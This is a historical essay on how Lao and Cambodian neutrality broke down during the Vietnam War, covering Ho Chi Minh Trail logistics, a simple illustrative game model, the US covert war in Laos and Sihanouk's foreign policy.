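The communist forces in South Vietnam got nearly all their food and fuel locally. They needed mainly weapons and ammunition from outside, and not much of either. An undated CIA worksheet, *Estimate of VC and PAVN Requirements for Logistic Support Needed from Abroad*, shows how American analysts calculated the amount.

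The analysts counted 110 battalions, 83 Viet Cong and 27 North Vietnamese. They assumed that each fought one day in 35, so about three were fighting on an average day. A battalion in combat used a third of its standard ammunition load, or 2.63 tons, so three used 7.9 tons a day. Replacement weapons, clothing and other equipment for the whole force added 4.2 tons, for a total of about 12 tons a day.

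Sixty bicycles carrying 400 pounds each could hold a day's supplies, about 12 tons. The journey took far longer than a day, so the Trail needed many times sixty bicycles, but that was still well within North Vietnam's means. The CIA's *Possible Effects of a Proposed US Course of Action on DRV Capability* (1966) put the supplies that reached the South from North Vietnam in 1965 at well under 10,000 tons and possibly under 5,000. North Vietnam imported about a million tons of goods that year, so these supplies equaled less than 1 percent of its imports.

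The estimates depend heavily on how often the battalions fought. If each one fought every third day, the worksheet's total rose to 125 tons. Another CIA study, which accounted for the growing number of North Vietnamese regular units, put the need for outside supplies at 50 to 70 tons a day. In the CIA's *VC/NVA Logistics*, some analysts disputed an official figure of 12 to 20 tons of ammunition a day.

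Even by the higher numbers, the North Vietnamese had a lot of spare capacity. The 1966 analysts found that supply traffic was far below the routes' limit and that the communists were still enlarging the routes, partly to keep traffic moving under heavier bombing. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, expected the road network to remain adequate even if it lost a third of its capacity and combat doubled. If supply needs doubled along with combat, two-thirds of the capacity would have to cover twice the current need, so the full capacity must have been at least three times the current need. An attacker would therefore have had to destroy more than two-thirds of it before the current level of fighting suffered.

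The communists could also adjust their demand for supplies. They built up stocks in the dry season, when the roads were passable, and lived off them during the rains. If a delivery came late, they could postpone an attack. The 1966 analysts expected about 4,500 reinforcements a month to keep arriving even under heavier bombing, though they thought the bombing would limit how far the communist army in the South could grow. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought the analysts had underestimated that effect.

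### What Hanoi wanted in Laos

Hanoi's main aim was to unite Vietnam, and the Trail served it directly. General Vo Nguyen Giap, who commanded the North Vietnamese army, later called the Trail "one of the strategic factors" in the victory, according to National Defence Journal. If Hanoi had closed it, the insurgents in the South would have had to fight with only the weapons they could capture or make.

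In the CIA's *Probable Communist Reactions to a US Course of Action* (1965), American intelligence agencies thought Hanoi would fear that giving up would cause morale to collapse among southern communists, many of whom would have to flee north or face execution. North Vietnam's leaders would also lose credibility at home after asking for so many sacrifices, and they believed they could outlast the United States. The agencies saw some advantages for Hanoi in a pause, since the bombing would stop, North Vietnam could rebuild, and a weak government in Saigon might fall later anyway. But they expected these advantages to count for less as long as Hanoi thought it was winning.

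This outside view dates from late 1965, when the war was much larger than in 1962. It fits what Hanoi did in 1962 but does not prove what the leaders said to each other when they signed.

North Vietnam publicly denied having troops in the South. Prime Minister Pham Van Dong told the journalist Stanley Karnow in 1966 that they were "a myth fabricated by the US imperialists". After the war he told Karnow that tens of thousands had gone down the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Hanoi's claim that Vietnam was one country could excuse sending troops across the demilitarized zone, but not through Laos.

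According to Benson, Souvanna Phouma had agreed not to acknowledge North Vietnamese forces in Laos if they withdrew after the Geneva agreement. Many of them stayed, but he helped to hide them by keeping quiet until June 1963.

Dommen believed that Hanoi wanted Laos as well as the Trail. In his view, North Vietnam and the Pathet Lao accepted neutralization as a tactical step towards communist control of Laos and Vietnam, and holding eastern Laos had become essential to them. Benson adopts this view, which is a historian's interpretation of their behaviour and does not rest on a document from Hanoi.

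There is good evidence that Hanoi wanted more from Laos than a supply corridor. It was building up the Pathet Lao years before it needed the Ho Chi Minh Trail. According to HistoryNet, Hanoi created a military advisory group for the movement five days before the 1954 Geneva negotiations ended, and the advisers stayed when the combat troops left. By early 1957 they had helped the Pathet Lao form eight main infantry battalions and two with heavy weapons. In April 1963, when Pathet Lao units joined an attack on Kong Le's neutralists on the Plain of Jars, far north of the Trail, North Vietnam sent three more battalions to the province. A government that wanted only a supply corridor had less reason to do this, although it might have wanted a friendly army on the corridor's northern flank.

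Even the smaller aim required foreign troops in eastern Laos for as long as the war in the South lasted, so the difference between the aims had limited importance for Lao neutrality.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple game shows why the promises of 1962 did not hold. North Vietnam and the United States each choose to respect Lao territory or use it. Each government's results are scored with invented numbers, and higher numbers are better.

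- An undisturbed route is worth 10 to North Vietnam. If the United States operates against it in Laos, the value drops to 6.
- Proof of a violation would cost North Vietnam 4 in reputation and foreign support. Because it hides its troops, the chance of proof is only one in four, so the expected cost is 1.
- The route costs the United States 8. American operations in Laos reduce the damage by 4, but the operations themselves cost 2 in lives, money and a broken promise.
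- If only the United States uses Laos, it gains 1 from a stronger position there and pays the same 2. North Vietnam loses 1.

In each cell of the table, North Vietnam's result comes first.

| | United States respects Laos | United States uses Laos |
|---|---|---|
| **North Vietnam respects Laos** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **North Vietnam uses Laos** | 9, −8 | 5, −6 |

North Vietnam does better by using Laos whatever the United States does. Its payoff is 9 rather than 0 if the United States stays out, and 5 rather than −1 if the United States goes in. The United States does better by staying out if North Vietnam stays out (0 rather than −1), but by going in if North Vietnam uses Laos (−6 rather than −8). So both end up using Laos.

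North Vietnam gets 5 when both sides violate Lao neutrality and 0 when both respect it. American retaliation reduces the gain from violating neutrality, but North Vietnam still prefers that to keeping its promise. The game is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players cheat although both would be better off if neither did. In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can keep the players honest when they meet repeatedly.

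The result depends on the assumption that the route was still worth a great deal to Hanoi while under attack. Hanoi's conduct supports this, since it kept the Trail open for sixteen years even though more than 20,000 soldiers and volunteers died on it, according to National Defence Journal.

Laos does not appear in the table. Neither government's result includes the harm to people living there, so neither has a reason in the game to avoid that harm.

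### What penalty would have been enough?

Better inspection would have helped less than the negotiators at Geneva hoped. If inspectors could prove every violation, North Vietnam's expected penalty would rise from 1 to 4, but using the route under American attack would still yield 2, against 0 for respecting Laos. Even with certain proof, the penalty would have to exceed 6 to make respecting Laos the better choice. If concealment reduced the chance of proof to one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 24, so even a severe threat would be much weaker.

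China and the Soviet Union were best placed to impose such a penalty, because North Vietnam produced very few of the weapons it sent south. Most came from China. But China did not want to stop the war, and by 1965 it was presenting Vietnam as proof of Mao's theory that local "wars of liberation" could defeat the United States. The Soviet Union had more reason to want quiet in Laos, but Khrushchev told Harriman in Moscow in April 1963 that he could do nothing to influence the communist signatories. In 1966 American analysts expected both powers to feel compelled to keep supplying Hanoi for as long as it wanted to fight.

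The United States could punish North Vietnam by bombing it, but in December 1965 American intelligence agencies doubted that even heavier bombing would by itself change Hanoi's policy. The military intelligence chiefs partly disagreed. They thought sustained bombing, together with more American troops in the South, might eventually make Hanoi reconsider.

The United States could also have made the route worthless by blocking it on the ground. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, proposed invading Laos to do this. The invasion would have taken three divisions and put an American army in a country whose neutrality the United States had promised to respect. President Johnson refused to widen the war.

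The 1962 agreement covered only Laos, and it required North Vietnam to give up its supply route while the war in South Vietnam still depended on it. A settlement in South Vietnam would have removed the need for the Trail.

### Did Washington break the agreement first?

The United States never fully left Laos either, because it kept supporting the highland irregulars. Even the official Vietnam War Commemoration calls the CIA's programmes a violation.

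The American record before 1962 strengthens the objection. HistoryNet reports that four teams of US Special Forces were training Lao soldiers before the end of 1958, despite the limits in the 1954 ceasefire, and that another 108 Special Forces men began arriving in July 1959. The CIA concluded in a 1959 intelligence estimate that the communists had returned to guerrilla war mainly in reaction to the Lao government's tougher line and recent American initiatives. Washington therefore bears some of the blame for the renewed civil war, but Hanoi had also left advisers behind in Laos in 1954, before any of these Americans arrived.

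Some of the American aid after 1962 was probably lawful, since the Protocol allowed arms imports for defence. Souvanna asked the United States in September 1962 to keep supplying the royal army, and in November he made a similar request for the neutralists. He also approved relief flights to refugees in the highlands. Supplies for the irregulars were harder to justify. In January 1963 Souphanouvong, the Pathet Lao leader and a deputy prime minister, complained that the coalition had never approved deliveries to anti-communist groups in outlying areas. He wanted either the Control Commission to supervise the flights or the aircraft to leave.

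But American support for the irregulars does not explain why North Vietnam kept the Trail. The route ran through Laos before the agreement, and North Vietnamese troops were still guarding it after the October deadline. According to Benson, the CIA briefly suspended its support for the irregulars in late 1962. Kennedy approved new covert deliveries to them on 10 April 1963, after the attack on Kong Le. The irregulars around the Plain of Jars might explain why Hanoi kept troops in the north, but not why it stationed battalions along the southern passes, where supplies for South Vietnam crossed.

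The outcome of the game is the same if Washington had its own reasons to break the agreement. Suppose the United States gained 3 instead of 1 by using Laos while North Vietnam stayed out. Its result in that case would rise from −1 to 1, and it would enter Laos whatever North Vietnam did. North Vietnam's results would not change, so it would still use the Trail.

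## How the Lao government lost its neutrality

The coalition that took office in June 1962 had one prime minister, but each of its three factions had its own army. On 27 November the factions agreed to form a single national army and a mixed police force for Vientiane. They never formed either, and each army kept its own territory, commanders and foreign supplier. Kong Le's neutralist army would soon lose its supplier.

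### The neutralists change suppliers

Kong Le's troops shared the Plain of Jars with the Pathet Lao. The two forces had adjacent headquarters near the town of Khang Khay, used the same airfield and relied on the same Soviet airlift. According to Benson, the Pathet Lao gradually cut the supplies reaching the neutralists, including ammunition, to make Kong Le dependent on them. In late September 1962 Kong Le stopped making anti-American speeches and asked Leonard Unger, the new American ambassador, for humanitarian aid. The Soviet airlift ended in December.

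The Americans were willing to replace it. The embassy set up a Requirements Office inside its civilian aid mission to handle military supplies, and staffed it largely with retired soldiers. Souvanna Phouma had asked for this aid, but the deliveries helped split the neutralists. On 27 November, the day of the agreement on a single army, gunners on the Plain shot down an American-chartered plane bringing supplies to Kong Le. The gunners probably served under Colonel Deuan Sounnalath, a neutralist officer who had fallen out with Kong Le. Deuan's followers called themselves the Patriotic Neutralists and sided with the Pathet Lao.

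The neutralists wanted to stay independent of both sides, but they made no weapons of their own and had to get their ammunition from one side or the other.

### The coalition empties

On 12 February 1963 an assassin killed Colonel Kettsana, Kong Le's right-hand man and a growing critic of the Pathet Lao. Benson thinks Deuan was probably responsible. On 1 April the foreign minister, Quinim Pholsena, who favoured the Pathet Lao, was killed by his own bodyguard, most likely in revenge. Two days later one of Kong Le's intelligence officers was also dead.

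The Pathet Lao ministers then left Vientiane, saying they were not safe there. They had some reason to be afraid, because a right-wing police force controlled the city and had been arresting and humiliating its opponents. Souvanna kept their names on the cabinet list, appointed acting ministers or did their work himself, and repeatedly told them they could return. According to Country Studies' *The Secret War*, an online copy of part of the Library of Congress study, he still kept the seats vacant years later.

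Within a week of Quinim's death, Deuan's men and the Pathet Lao attacked Kong Le and drove him from the eastern part of the Plain, although a joint ceasefire committee had held 58 official meetings since the previous July. Kong Le was still reluctant to take American military help, so the CIA recalled Jack Mathews, an officer he knew well, from a posting in Africa to persuade him. Ammunition began to arrive in late April. CIA-backed Hmong fighters also appeared on the hills above the Pathet Lao positions, which helped Kong Le get most of his men out.

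In June, Kennedy approved equipment for two more neutralist battalions and six fighter-bombers for the royal air force. He also approved more guerrilla units, more Thai advisers, and operations by South Vietnamese special forces in southern Laos. Arms for the Lao army could be classed as defence aid under the Protocol, but the foreign advisers and special forces could not.

American supplies reached the neutralists through channels that General Phoumi controlled. By August Kong Le was worried that Phoumi would absorb his army, and one of his generals asked the Americans for direct deliveries. A group of neutralist officers under Lieutenant Colonel Leuang Kongvongsa wanted to depend on neither the right nor the left. An assassin killed Leuang on 5 December.

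### The coups of 1964

Souvanna, still looking for a settlement, went to Beijing and Hanoi in early April 1964. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, advised him to separate the question of Laos from that of Vietnam. In Hanoi, General Giap told him that North Vietnam could not tolerate any troops on the Plain of Jars except the Pathet Lao. Unger wanted Washington to welcome Zhou's advice publicly, but it did not. The historian Arthur Dommen, whom Benson follows, thinks the Americans missed a chance to use China against Hanoi. But even with Chinese help, separating the two questions would have required Hanoi to give up the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

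Souvanna's deputies were also drawing foreign armies into Laos. Souphanouvong depended on North Vietnamese troops. Phoumi met South Vietnam's ruler, General Khanh, three times that spring to plan joint operations in southern Laos. Khanh wanted his soldiers to be able to pursue the Viet Cong up to ten kilometres across the border.

The three factions met on the Plain on 17 April but reached no agreement. Souvanna returned to Vientiane and told an American diplomat that he meant to resign. Before dawn on 19 April, General Siho Lamphouthacoul, who commanded the right-wing police, seized the capital with the help of the local army commander, General Kouprasith Abhay, and arrested Souvanna. Unger hurried back from a conference in South Vietnam and told the generals that Washington supported Souvanna. Facing the probable loss of American aid, they agreed on 23 April that he could stay in office.

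The coup failed to remove Souvanna, but its leaders got much of what they wanted. On 2 May Souvanna announced a merger of the neutralist and right-wing armies, without the Pathet Lao. He also took the defence ministry from Phoumi, whom the coup leaders considered too powerful. Phoumi announced that two left-leaning neutralists would lose their cabinet posts. Unger thought that Souvanna's own mistakes and pressure from others had left him in a position that contradicted much of what he had stood for.

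In August Phoumi attempted a coup with a training battalion, and Kouprasith's troops crushed it. Phoumi fled to Thailand after another failed coup in January 1965. William Sullivan, by then the American ambassador, later doubted that Phoumi had been involved in it. Baird recounts that Kong Le left in October 1966, after a "forcible invitation" to go to Indonesia. The royal army then took over his 12,000 men.

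### Souvanna authorises the bombing

On 27 April 1964, while Vientiane was still in turmoil, the Pathet Lao attacked Kong Le again. By 16 May they had pushed him off the Plain altogether. Three days later, at a dinner with Western diplomats, Souvanna complained bitterly of a Pathet Lao betrayal. He asked Unger what the United States was waiting for, and why it did not bomb North Vietnam and China.

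On 21 May Souvanna authorised American air operations over Laos. *Sibling Rivalry* (Wolfson-Ford, 2023) reconstructs the decision from his private diaries and an official Air Force history. The flights began as "armed reconnaissance", with American pilots in planes with Royal Lao Air Force markings. In early June Pathet Lao gunners shot down two American jets. Washington sent armed escorts, which were attacking Pathet Lao headquarters by 9 June. The Americans made the losses and the retaliation public, but not the full extent of their involvement (HISTORY.com, *U.S. reconnaissance jet shot down over Laos*, 2009).

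Souvanna's first concern was the Plain of Jars. According to Baird, Souvanna approved strikes on the Trail in principle on 31 July 1964 and agreed to heavier bombing in the south in March 1965. He insisted on regular briefings and on sparing civilians. Ambassador Sullivan therefore restricted bombing near villages, which brought him into conflict with General Westmoreland.

Accounts differ on how much control Souvanna had over the bombing. Sullivan reminded Washington in March 1965 that it needed the Lao government's approval for new programmes and new targets. According to Wolfson-Ford, Souvanna sometimes stopped the bombing, and he put Khang Khay off limits, probably because Souphanouvong was there. Wolfson-Ford also says he had a say in aircraft, weapons and pilots. The Harvard Crimson, by contrast, reported that the US Air Force always decided how many missions to fly, when, and with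 which planes and bombs, and that even the ambassador had a say only over targets. These accounts agree that Souvanna could keep bombs away from particular places, but it is much less clear that he could limit how many fell elsewhere.

It was certainly Souvanna who demanded secrecy. According to the Air Force history, he thought it wiser to deny everything, as the communists did, even if that meant lying. Wolfson-Ford concludes that he forced American officials to lie to the world, which slightly overstates what happened in the first weeks. On 17 June the State Department told Unger that it preferred silence and would not "employ or endorse fabrications or false denials". When reporters asked President Johnson about the bombing in January 1965, he gave the evasive but true answer that the United States was known to be helping the Lao government defend itself. Sullivan later complained that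 Souvanna made him behave like the North Vietnamese ambassador "and deny it all".

Souphanouvong knew about the bombing, since planes hit his house in Khang Khay soon after it began. He wrote repeatedly to his half-brother Souvanna, asking him to stop the attacks and accusing him of ordering them. Souvanna's diaries contain 28 letters from Souphanouvong and only eight from Souvanna. By 1966 the brothers were exchanging insults, and the letters stopped from April 1968 to April 1970. Wolfson-Ford argues that the quarrel helped prolong the war because the two men never opened the peace talks they had discussed in December 1964. It may have, but neither man could have delivered a settlement that Hanoi or Washington refused.

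### An army run from the American embassy

The 1962 agreement barred American military advisers, so the CIA did their work. *Undercover Armies* (Ahern, 2006), a formerly secret history written for the CIA, describes the agency's office in Vientiane as the ambassador's "executive agent" for the war. The CIA recruited guerrillas, mostly from highland peoples, and supplied them with weapons, rice and pay from Udon Thani in Thailand. Their best-known commander was Vang Pao, a Hmong officer with headquarters at Long Tieng, in a mountain valley south of the Plain of Jars. According to Country Studies, there were at most 225 CIA personnel, about fifty of them case officers who dealt directly with the Lao units.

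By October 1968 the irregulars were almost as numerous as the regular army. The figures below come from a report that Baird cites.

| Force on the government side | Men |
|---|---|
| Royal army | 46,000 |
| CIA-supported irregulars | 39,000 |
| Neutralist troops, still counted separately | 8,500 |
| Regional defence forces | 5,000 |
| Air force and navy | 2,000 |

The irregulars therefore made up nearly two-fifths of the government's armed men, and Ahern credits them with most of the ground fighting. The royal army was weak and badly led. In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops overran the army's garrison at Nam Bac, north of Luang Prabang. Only about a third of its 3,278 soldiers got away and regrouped, and 600 prisoners joined the Pathet Lao.

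The Americans increasingly used the irregulars for the war in Vietnam. Ted Shackley took over the CIA's Vientiane office in July 1966 with orders to put Vietnam first. He pushed Vang Pao to move from guerrilla raids to conventional battles, which killed many more people. Bill Lair, the CIA officer who had built up the Hmong force since 1961, disagreed and left Laos. Hmong villagers repeatedly had to flee the fighting, abandoning their crops and animals.

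Thai soldiers helped make up for the losses. Thailand had 125 men in Laos in the mid-1960s and up to 20,000, whom it called volunteers, between 1970 and 1974. Baird counts about 5,000 Thais and 1,000 mainly Hmong fighters among the defenders of Long Tieng when the North Vietnamese besieged it in the winter of 1971–72. Country Studies gives a figure of about 10,000 Hmong irregulars and royal soldiers for the whole campaign, so the Thai share of the force is uncertain. Either way, the government in Vientiane could no longer defend its most important northern base without foreign troops.

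The dependence also affected decisions that should have been the Lao government's own. In June 1964 the government planned an offensive to clear two main roads. The State Department's *104. Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Laos* shows officials in Washington discussing the plan and drafting what Unger should tell Souvanna. They wanted the Lao government to act "on own responsibility" and to understand that further American help would be limited. Until they had settled their position, the embassy was not to consult the Lao government about it.

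### What Souvanna's consent changed

A government may normally invite foreign forces to help it repel an attack. Souvanna led the recognised government of Laos, and North Vietnamese troops were fighting on its territory without permission. His consent is therefore a good answer to the charge that the United States committed aggression against Laos. Wolfson-Ford argues that his consent also makes the Lao leaders partly responsible for the bombing, without reducing American responsibility.

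Souvanna's consent is a weak defense against the charge that Washington broke the 1962 agreement. The United States had promised to keep its military personnel out of Laos, and it had made that promise to twelve other governments as well as the Lao government, which could not release it alone. By consenting, Souvanna also broke his own government's promise to admit no foreign forces.

Souvanna's authority to consent to the bombing was also doubtful. The coalition's rule of unanimity gave the Pathet Lao a veto, and they opposed the bombing. Souvanna could reply that ministers who had left the capital and whose troops were attacking the government had forfeited their veto. But he was keeping their seats open to show that the coalition still existed, which implied that its unanimity rule still applied.

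Country Studies argues that American support was technically not a violation, because Laos joined no alliance, the United States had no bases or ground troops there, and civilian companies flew the supplies. This argument conflicts with the Protocol, which counted foreign advisers and even civilians handling war supplies as military personnel. Country Studies itself describes American military pilots who directed air strikes in civilian clothes after the Defense Department removed their names from its rosters.

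Unger did not believe the technical defence either. In the State Department's *100. Telegram From the Embassy in Laos to the Department of State*, sent in late June 1964, he told Washington that some American actions were "clearly in violation of Accords". American officials had publicly justified these actions by saying that constant communist violations released the United States from its obligations, and Unger asked whether Washington still considered itself bound. The officials' argument had some force, since treaty law generally lets a state suspend its obligations towards a party that has seriously broken its own. But that rule does not obviously excuse secret violations by a government that still publicly supports the treaty.

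The target also affected how far the bombing departed from neutrality. When American planes attacked troops advancing on Kong Le, they were helping Laos resist an invasion, and the Hague rules allow a neutral to resist by force. Bombing the Trail is harder to judge. A neutral has a duty to stop belligerent traffic, and Laos could not do so alone, but the Americans bombed the Trail mainly to help South Vietnam, so Laos was letting one belligerent use its airspace to attack the other's supply line.

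The base at Phou Pha Thi, a mountain in north-eastern Laos, could not be justified as defensive, because the United States used it to attack neighbouring North Vietnam. Its radar and navigation equipment guided American bombers to targets around Hanoi until the North Vietnamese captured it in March 1968.

Souvanna had little freedom when he agreed to all this. The United States paid his army, and an American ambassador had saved his government a month before he authorised the first flights. Still, he had asked for bombing before anyone pressed him to accept it, and Baird finds him hawkish about it at times. King Savang Vatthana also wanted the flights to continue. Souvanna seems to have chosen American help because he thought the alternative was a North Vietnamese conquest, and he then had little means of refusing what the Americans wanted in return.

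### Why nobody denounced the agreement

By the summer of 1964 neither the United States nor North Vietnam was keeping the 1962 agreement, but both still said they supported it. If the United States had openly ended Lao neutrality, it would have destroyed what Ahern calls the basis for a negotiated peace. It might also have brought down Souvanna, whom Britain, France and the Soviet Union respected, and the Americans had no comparable replacement. Unger opposed sending an official military advisory group in May 1964 because it would openly violate the agreement and tie American prestige to an "inept and uninspired army".

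The Americans did not want to renegotiate the agreement either. When President de Gaulle of France called for a new conference on Laos on 20 May, Washington resisted, mainly because the delegates would probably also have discussed making Vietnam neutral. Unger expected any new agreement to be worse than the old one.

Sullivan explained Souvanna's secrecy about the bombing in similar terms. As long as Souvanna remained neutral in public, he could count on Soviet support. If he admitted the bombing, Sullivan expected the Soviet Union to denounce him and perhaps break off relations, and North Vietnam might then invade in full force. Souvanna also had his reputation to protect, since he and Souphanouvong were arguing over which of them was the true neutralist.

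No document from Hanoi explains why North Vietnam kept up the pretence, but its interests are fairly clear. By denying that it had troops in Laos, it could accuse the Americans of breaking the agreement without answering for its own violations. If it had renounced the agreement, Johnson would have had one less reason to refuse Westmoreland's plan to put an army across the Trail. The Soviet leaders probably made a similar calculation. In April 1963 the American ambassador in Moscow thought they saw advantages in a "Geneva façade" that let the Pathet Lao wear down the neutralists without a confrontation between the great powers.

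Each government could therefore violate the agreement without consequences because the others stayed silent. The failure of inspection also helped the Americans. According to a State Department memorandum on spraying defoliants in Laos, the Pathet Lao had kept the Control Commission from doing its work. Officials planned not to acknowledge the spraying or comment on it if asked.

### Did the pretence limit the war?

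There is a reasonable case that the 1962 Geneva agreement restrained both sides. The United States never sent regular ground divisions into Laos, and its ambassador could overrule generals about targets. North Vietnam did not take Vientiane or Luang Prabang. Ahern notes that in February 1973 the royal government still held nearly as much territory as in 1962. If either side had renounced the agreement, it would have had less reason to hold back.

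But the restraint had other causes. Taylor had concluded in 1961 that geography would make a large American war in Laos almost impossible to supply, and Johnson did not want to widen the war. North Vietnam needed its best troops for the South. Ambassador Sullivan's warning of a full invasion was a prediction that no one ever tested.

The limits also weakened while the pretence continued. According to The Harvard Crimson, the ambassador had real control over targets only until November 1968, when the Air Force began to gain influence. In 1970 the Americans began using B-52 heavy bombers in northern Laos. In February 1971 the South Vietnamese army invaded southern Laos to cut the Trail, but after a few weeks it was retreating in disorder.

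Secrecy probably helped to keep American ground troops out of Laos and the Soviet embassy open. It did much less to protect people from the bombing, because it made the air war harder to debate in the United States. American aircraft flew 580,000 bombing missions over Laos in nine years, more than the public heard about at the time.

### The ceasefire of 1973 and the takeover of 1975

The United States and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in January 1973, and the Americans wanted Laos to follow quickly. Souvanna's side resisted at first. In early February Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, visited Vientiane. According to Baird, Kissinger told Souvanna privately that the United States would stop funding the Lao government and army unless Souvanna agreed to make peace with the Pathet Lao. Baird bases this account on interviews with two Lao figures decades later.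 It is plausible, because Harriman had forced Phoumi into the 1962 coalition in much the same way.

Souvanna gave way, and representatives of his government and the Pathet Lao signed the Vientiane Agreement on 21 February 1973. The agreement led to another coalition and a short period of relative peace. In August General Thao Ma, a former head of the royal air force, tried to stop the process. He took a plane and bombed Kouprasith's house and office, but soldiers shot him down and then killed him, apparently on Kouprasith's orders. In May 1974 the coalition unanimously adopted a programme of national reconstruction that Souphanouvong had proposed.

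The arrangement lasted until the communists won in South Vietnam and Cambodia in April 1975. In early May, several right-wing ministers fled Laos after student protests organised by the Pathet Lao. On 14 May, aircraft took Vang Pao and about 2,500 other northern leaders and their relatives from Long Tieng to Thailand, leaving most of his soldiers behind. The Pathet Lao gradually took over the government. Ahern attributes the collapse to the fall of South Vietnam, while Baird adds that feuds among the non-communist elite made the takeover easier.

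From June the new authorities sent former officials and soldiers to re-education camps in remote provinces, where many died. They pressed the king to give up his throne, and on 2 December 1975 they proclaimed the Lao People's Democratic Republic. In 1977 they arrested the king and most of his family and sent them to the camps. According to Baird, all of them died there of malnutrition and illness.

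## How Sihanouk tried to keep Cambodia neutral

Until 1970 Norodom Sihanouk decided Cambodia's foreign policy, and he did not face rival armies like the three in Laos. The French put him on the throne in 1941, when he was 19, because they expected him to be compliant. He pressed them into granting full independence in November 1953. In March 1955 he gave up the crown to his father and founded a political movement, the Sangkum, which won every seat in parliament that September. The Sangkum used strong-arm tactics when it needed them, the CIA analyst John Taylor notes in *Prince Sihanouk and the New Order in Southeast Asia*. Taylor also thinks no other leader in Asia held so much power and kept so much of his people's affection.

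In 1957 Cambodia's parliament passed a law that declared the kingdom neutral and ruled out military alliances. As a domestic law, it did not bind other countries. Their only general promise to Cambodia was still the unsigned Geneva declaration of 1954.

American analysts estimated in 1959 that nearly all politically aware Cambodians supported neutrality. But Sihanouk alone decided whose aid to accept and whose violations to overlook, sometimes in anger. In 1958, he recognised communist China while angry about his reception on a visit to Bangkok.

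### Aid from both blocs

The United States began giving Cambodia direct economic and military aid in 1955, and France trained the army. In February 1956 Sihanouk visited Beijing, and by June China had agreed to provide $22.4 million in goods and services over two years. In July the Soviet Union promised to build and equip a hospital in Phnom Penh, and Poland offered to add a wing. American aid, about $30 million a year by 1963, was worth considerably more, but the communist aid gave Sihanouk an alternative if Washington attached conditions.

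Sihanouk's neighbours disliked his neutrality. In February 1956 South Vietnam closed its border to Cambodian trade, much of which went down the Mekong to Saigon. It gave no reason, but most observers thought President Ngo Dinh Diem was angry about Sihanouk's complaints of border violations and his friendliness towards Beijing. Sihanouk believed the Americans had arranged the blockade to force him into SEATO, but according to Taylor, they pressed South Vietnam to lift it.

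The blockade also made the Cambodians hurry to finish a deep-water port at Sihanoukville, on the Gulf of Thailand, so that their trade would not depend on South Vietnam. Ten years later, Chinese ships were unloading weapons there for the war against South Vietnam.

### The guarantee Sihanouk wanted

Sihanouk feared that Thailand and Vietnam would divide Cambodia between them. Saigon began as a Cambodian settlement. According to Sarkisyanz (1969), Cambodia's final loss of the surrounding region to Vietnam came in 1758.

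In February 1959 Sihanouk's army crushed a revolt led by Dap Chhuon, a powerful official whom Thailand and South Vietnam had financed. The Chinese and French had warned Sihanouk in advance. The Cambodians learned from interrogating the plotters that the CIA had been in contact with Dap Chhuon. This does not prove that the agency ran the plot, and accounts differ on whether it also gave him money and weapons. In August a parcel bomb killed the palace's chief of protocol and narrowly missed Sihanouk's parents. Secret radio transmitters were also broadcasting propaganda against Sihanouk, and he became convinced that Washington wanted to overthrow him.

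Cambodia broke off relations with Thailand in October 1961. On 14 August 1962, three weeks after the agreement on Laos was signed, Sihanouk wrote to the other thirteen signatories, including the great powers, and asked them to guarantee Cambodia's neutrality and borders in a similar agreement. He cared most about the borders. In a speech that month he said, "Neutrality does not have a form but territory has a form."

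China and North Vietnam supported the proposal, and the Soviet Union did so "in principle". France also supported it but warned against including Sihanouk's claims to several provinces in South Vietnam, so he dropped them. Thailand and South Vietnam firmly opposed it. The United States, Britain and India avoided giving a clear answer. In early 1963, Sihanouk counted only five acceptances, from China, the Soviet Union, North Vietnam, France and Poland.

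The American embassy in Saigon warned that the South Vietnamese would see a border guarantee as American support for a country ready to work with the communists. American officials spent months asking for clarification. Taylor agrees that Sihanouk's proposal needed clarifying, since its terms changed from week to week. He also faults Sihanouk for making no effort to win over Thailand and South Vietnam, without whom the guarantee would have meant little.

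The conference probably would not have protected Cambodia even if it had met. Hanoi liked the idea, but despite signing the agreement on Laos, it had kept its troops there. A similar guarantee for Cambodia would have strengthened its complaints about Thailand and South Vietnam but would not have removed a North Vietnamese army.

### The break with the United States

In April 1963 Sihanouk accepted fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns from the Soviet Union. Until then only France and the United States had given him military aid. In August he broke off relations with South Vietnam.

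Then, in early November, army officers in Saigon overthrew and killed Diem. In *Good Questions, Wrong Answers*, a formerly secret CIA monograph, Ahern (2004) writes that Sihanouk apparently suspected American involvement and reduced the American presence in Cambodia to avoid the same fate. On 5 November he threatened to end American aid unless the hostile broadcasts by the Khmer Serei, an exile movement led by his old rival Son Ngoc Thanh, stopped by the end of the year.

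The radio stopped broadcasting for more than a week, and Sihanouk seemed to reconsider. Then officials publicly questioned two captured members of the movement. It emerged that the Americans had given the transmitters to the South Vietnamese, who had passed them on to the movement. On 19 November Sihanouk cancelled all American aid and expelled the staff who ran it.

China promised full support if the United States or its allies invaded, which Taylor calls a limited commitment. Lon Nol, Cambodia's defence minister, claimed that a secret 1962 treaty already provided for Chinese troops. Taylor thinks an understanding of this kind was possible, but he could not confirm it.

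In March 1964 a government-sponsored demonstration turned into a riot that badly damaged the American and British missions. In a Paris lecture that June, reported in NZPA-Reuter's *Cambodian Neutrality*, Sihanouk said that Cambodia was fighting American imperialism to keep its neutrality, not for ideological reasons. He broke off diplomatic relations with the United States in May 1965, two months after the first American combat troops landed in South Vietnam.

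CIA officials disagreed about Sihanouk's motives. Taylor gave most weight to Sihanouk's personal hatred of the United States. Other analysts thought he was preparing for a communist victory. In an August 1962 magazine article, he had predicted that Cambodia would one day become a "People's Republic", and he hoped that China would keep Vietnam from absorbing it. After the aid break, the agency's Office of National Estimates was confident that he did not want to abandon neutrality. Sihanouk was capable of both hatred and calculation, but calculation more easily explains his return towards Washington in 1969.

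### How the base areas and the port route began

In the spring of 1962 Sihanouk was still trying to keep the Vietnamese communists out of Cambodia. His adviser Penn Nouth went to Beijing, and according to a senior Cambodian official, one of his aims was to have China persuade Hanoi that the Viet Cong must respect the border.

The war made neutrality much harder to maintain. From mid-1965 American troops were attacking communist units in South Vietnam, and these units used the Cambodian side of the border to rest, treat their wounded and prepare for the next attack. Sihanouk's army was too weak to expel them and no longer had American support. He let them stay, and their camps and depots eventually stretched from the far north-east to the southern end of the border.

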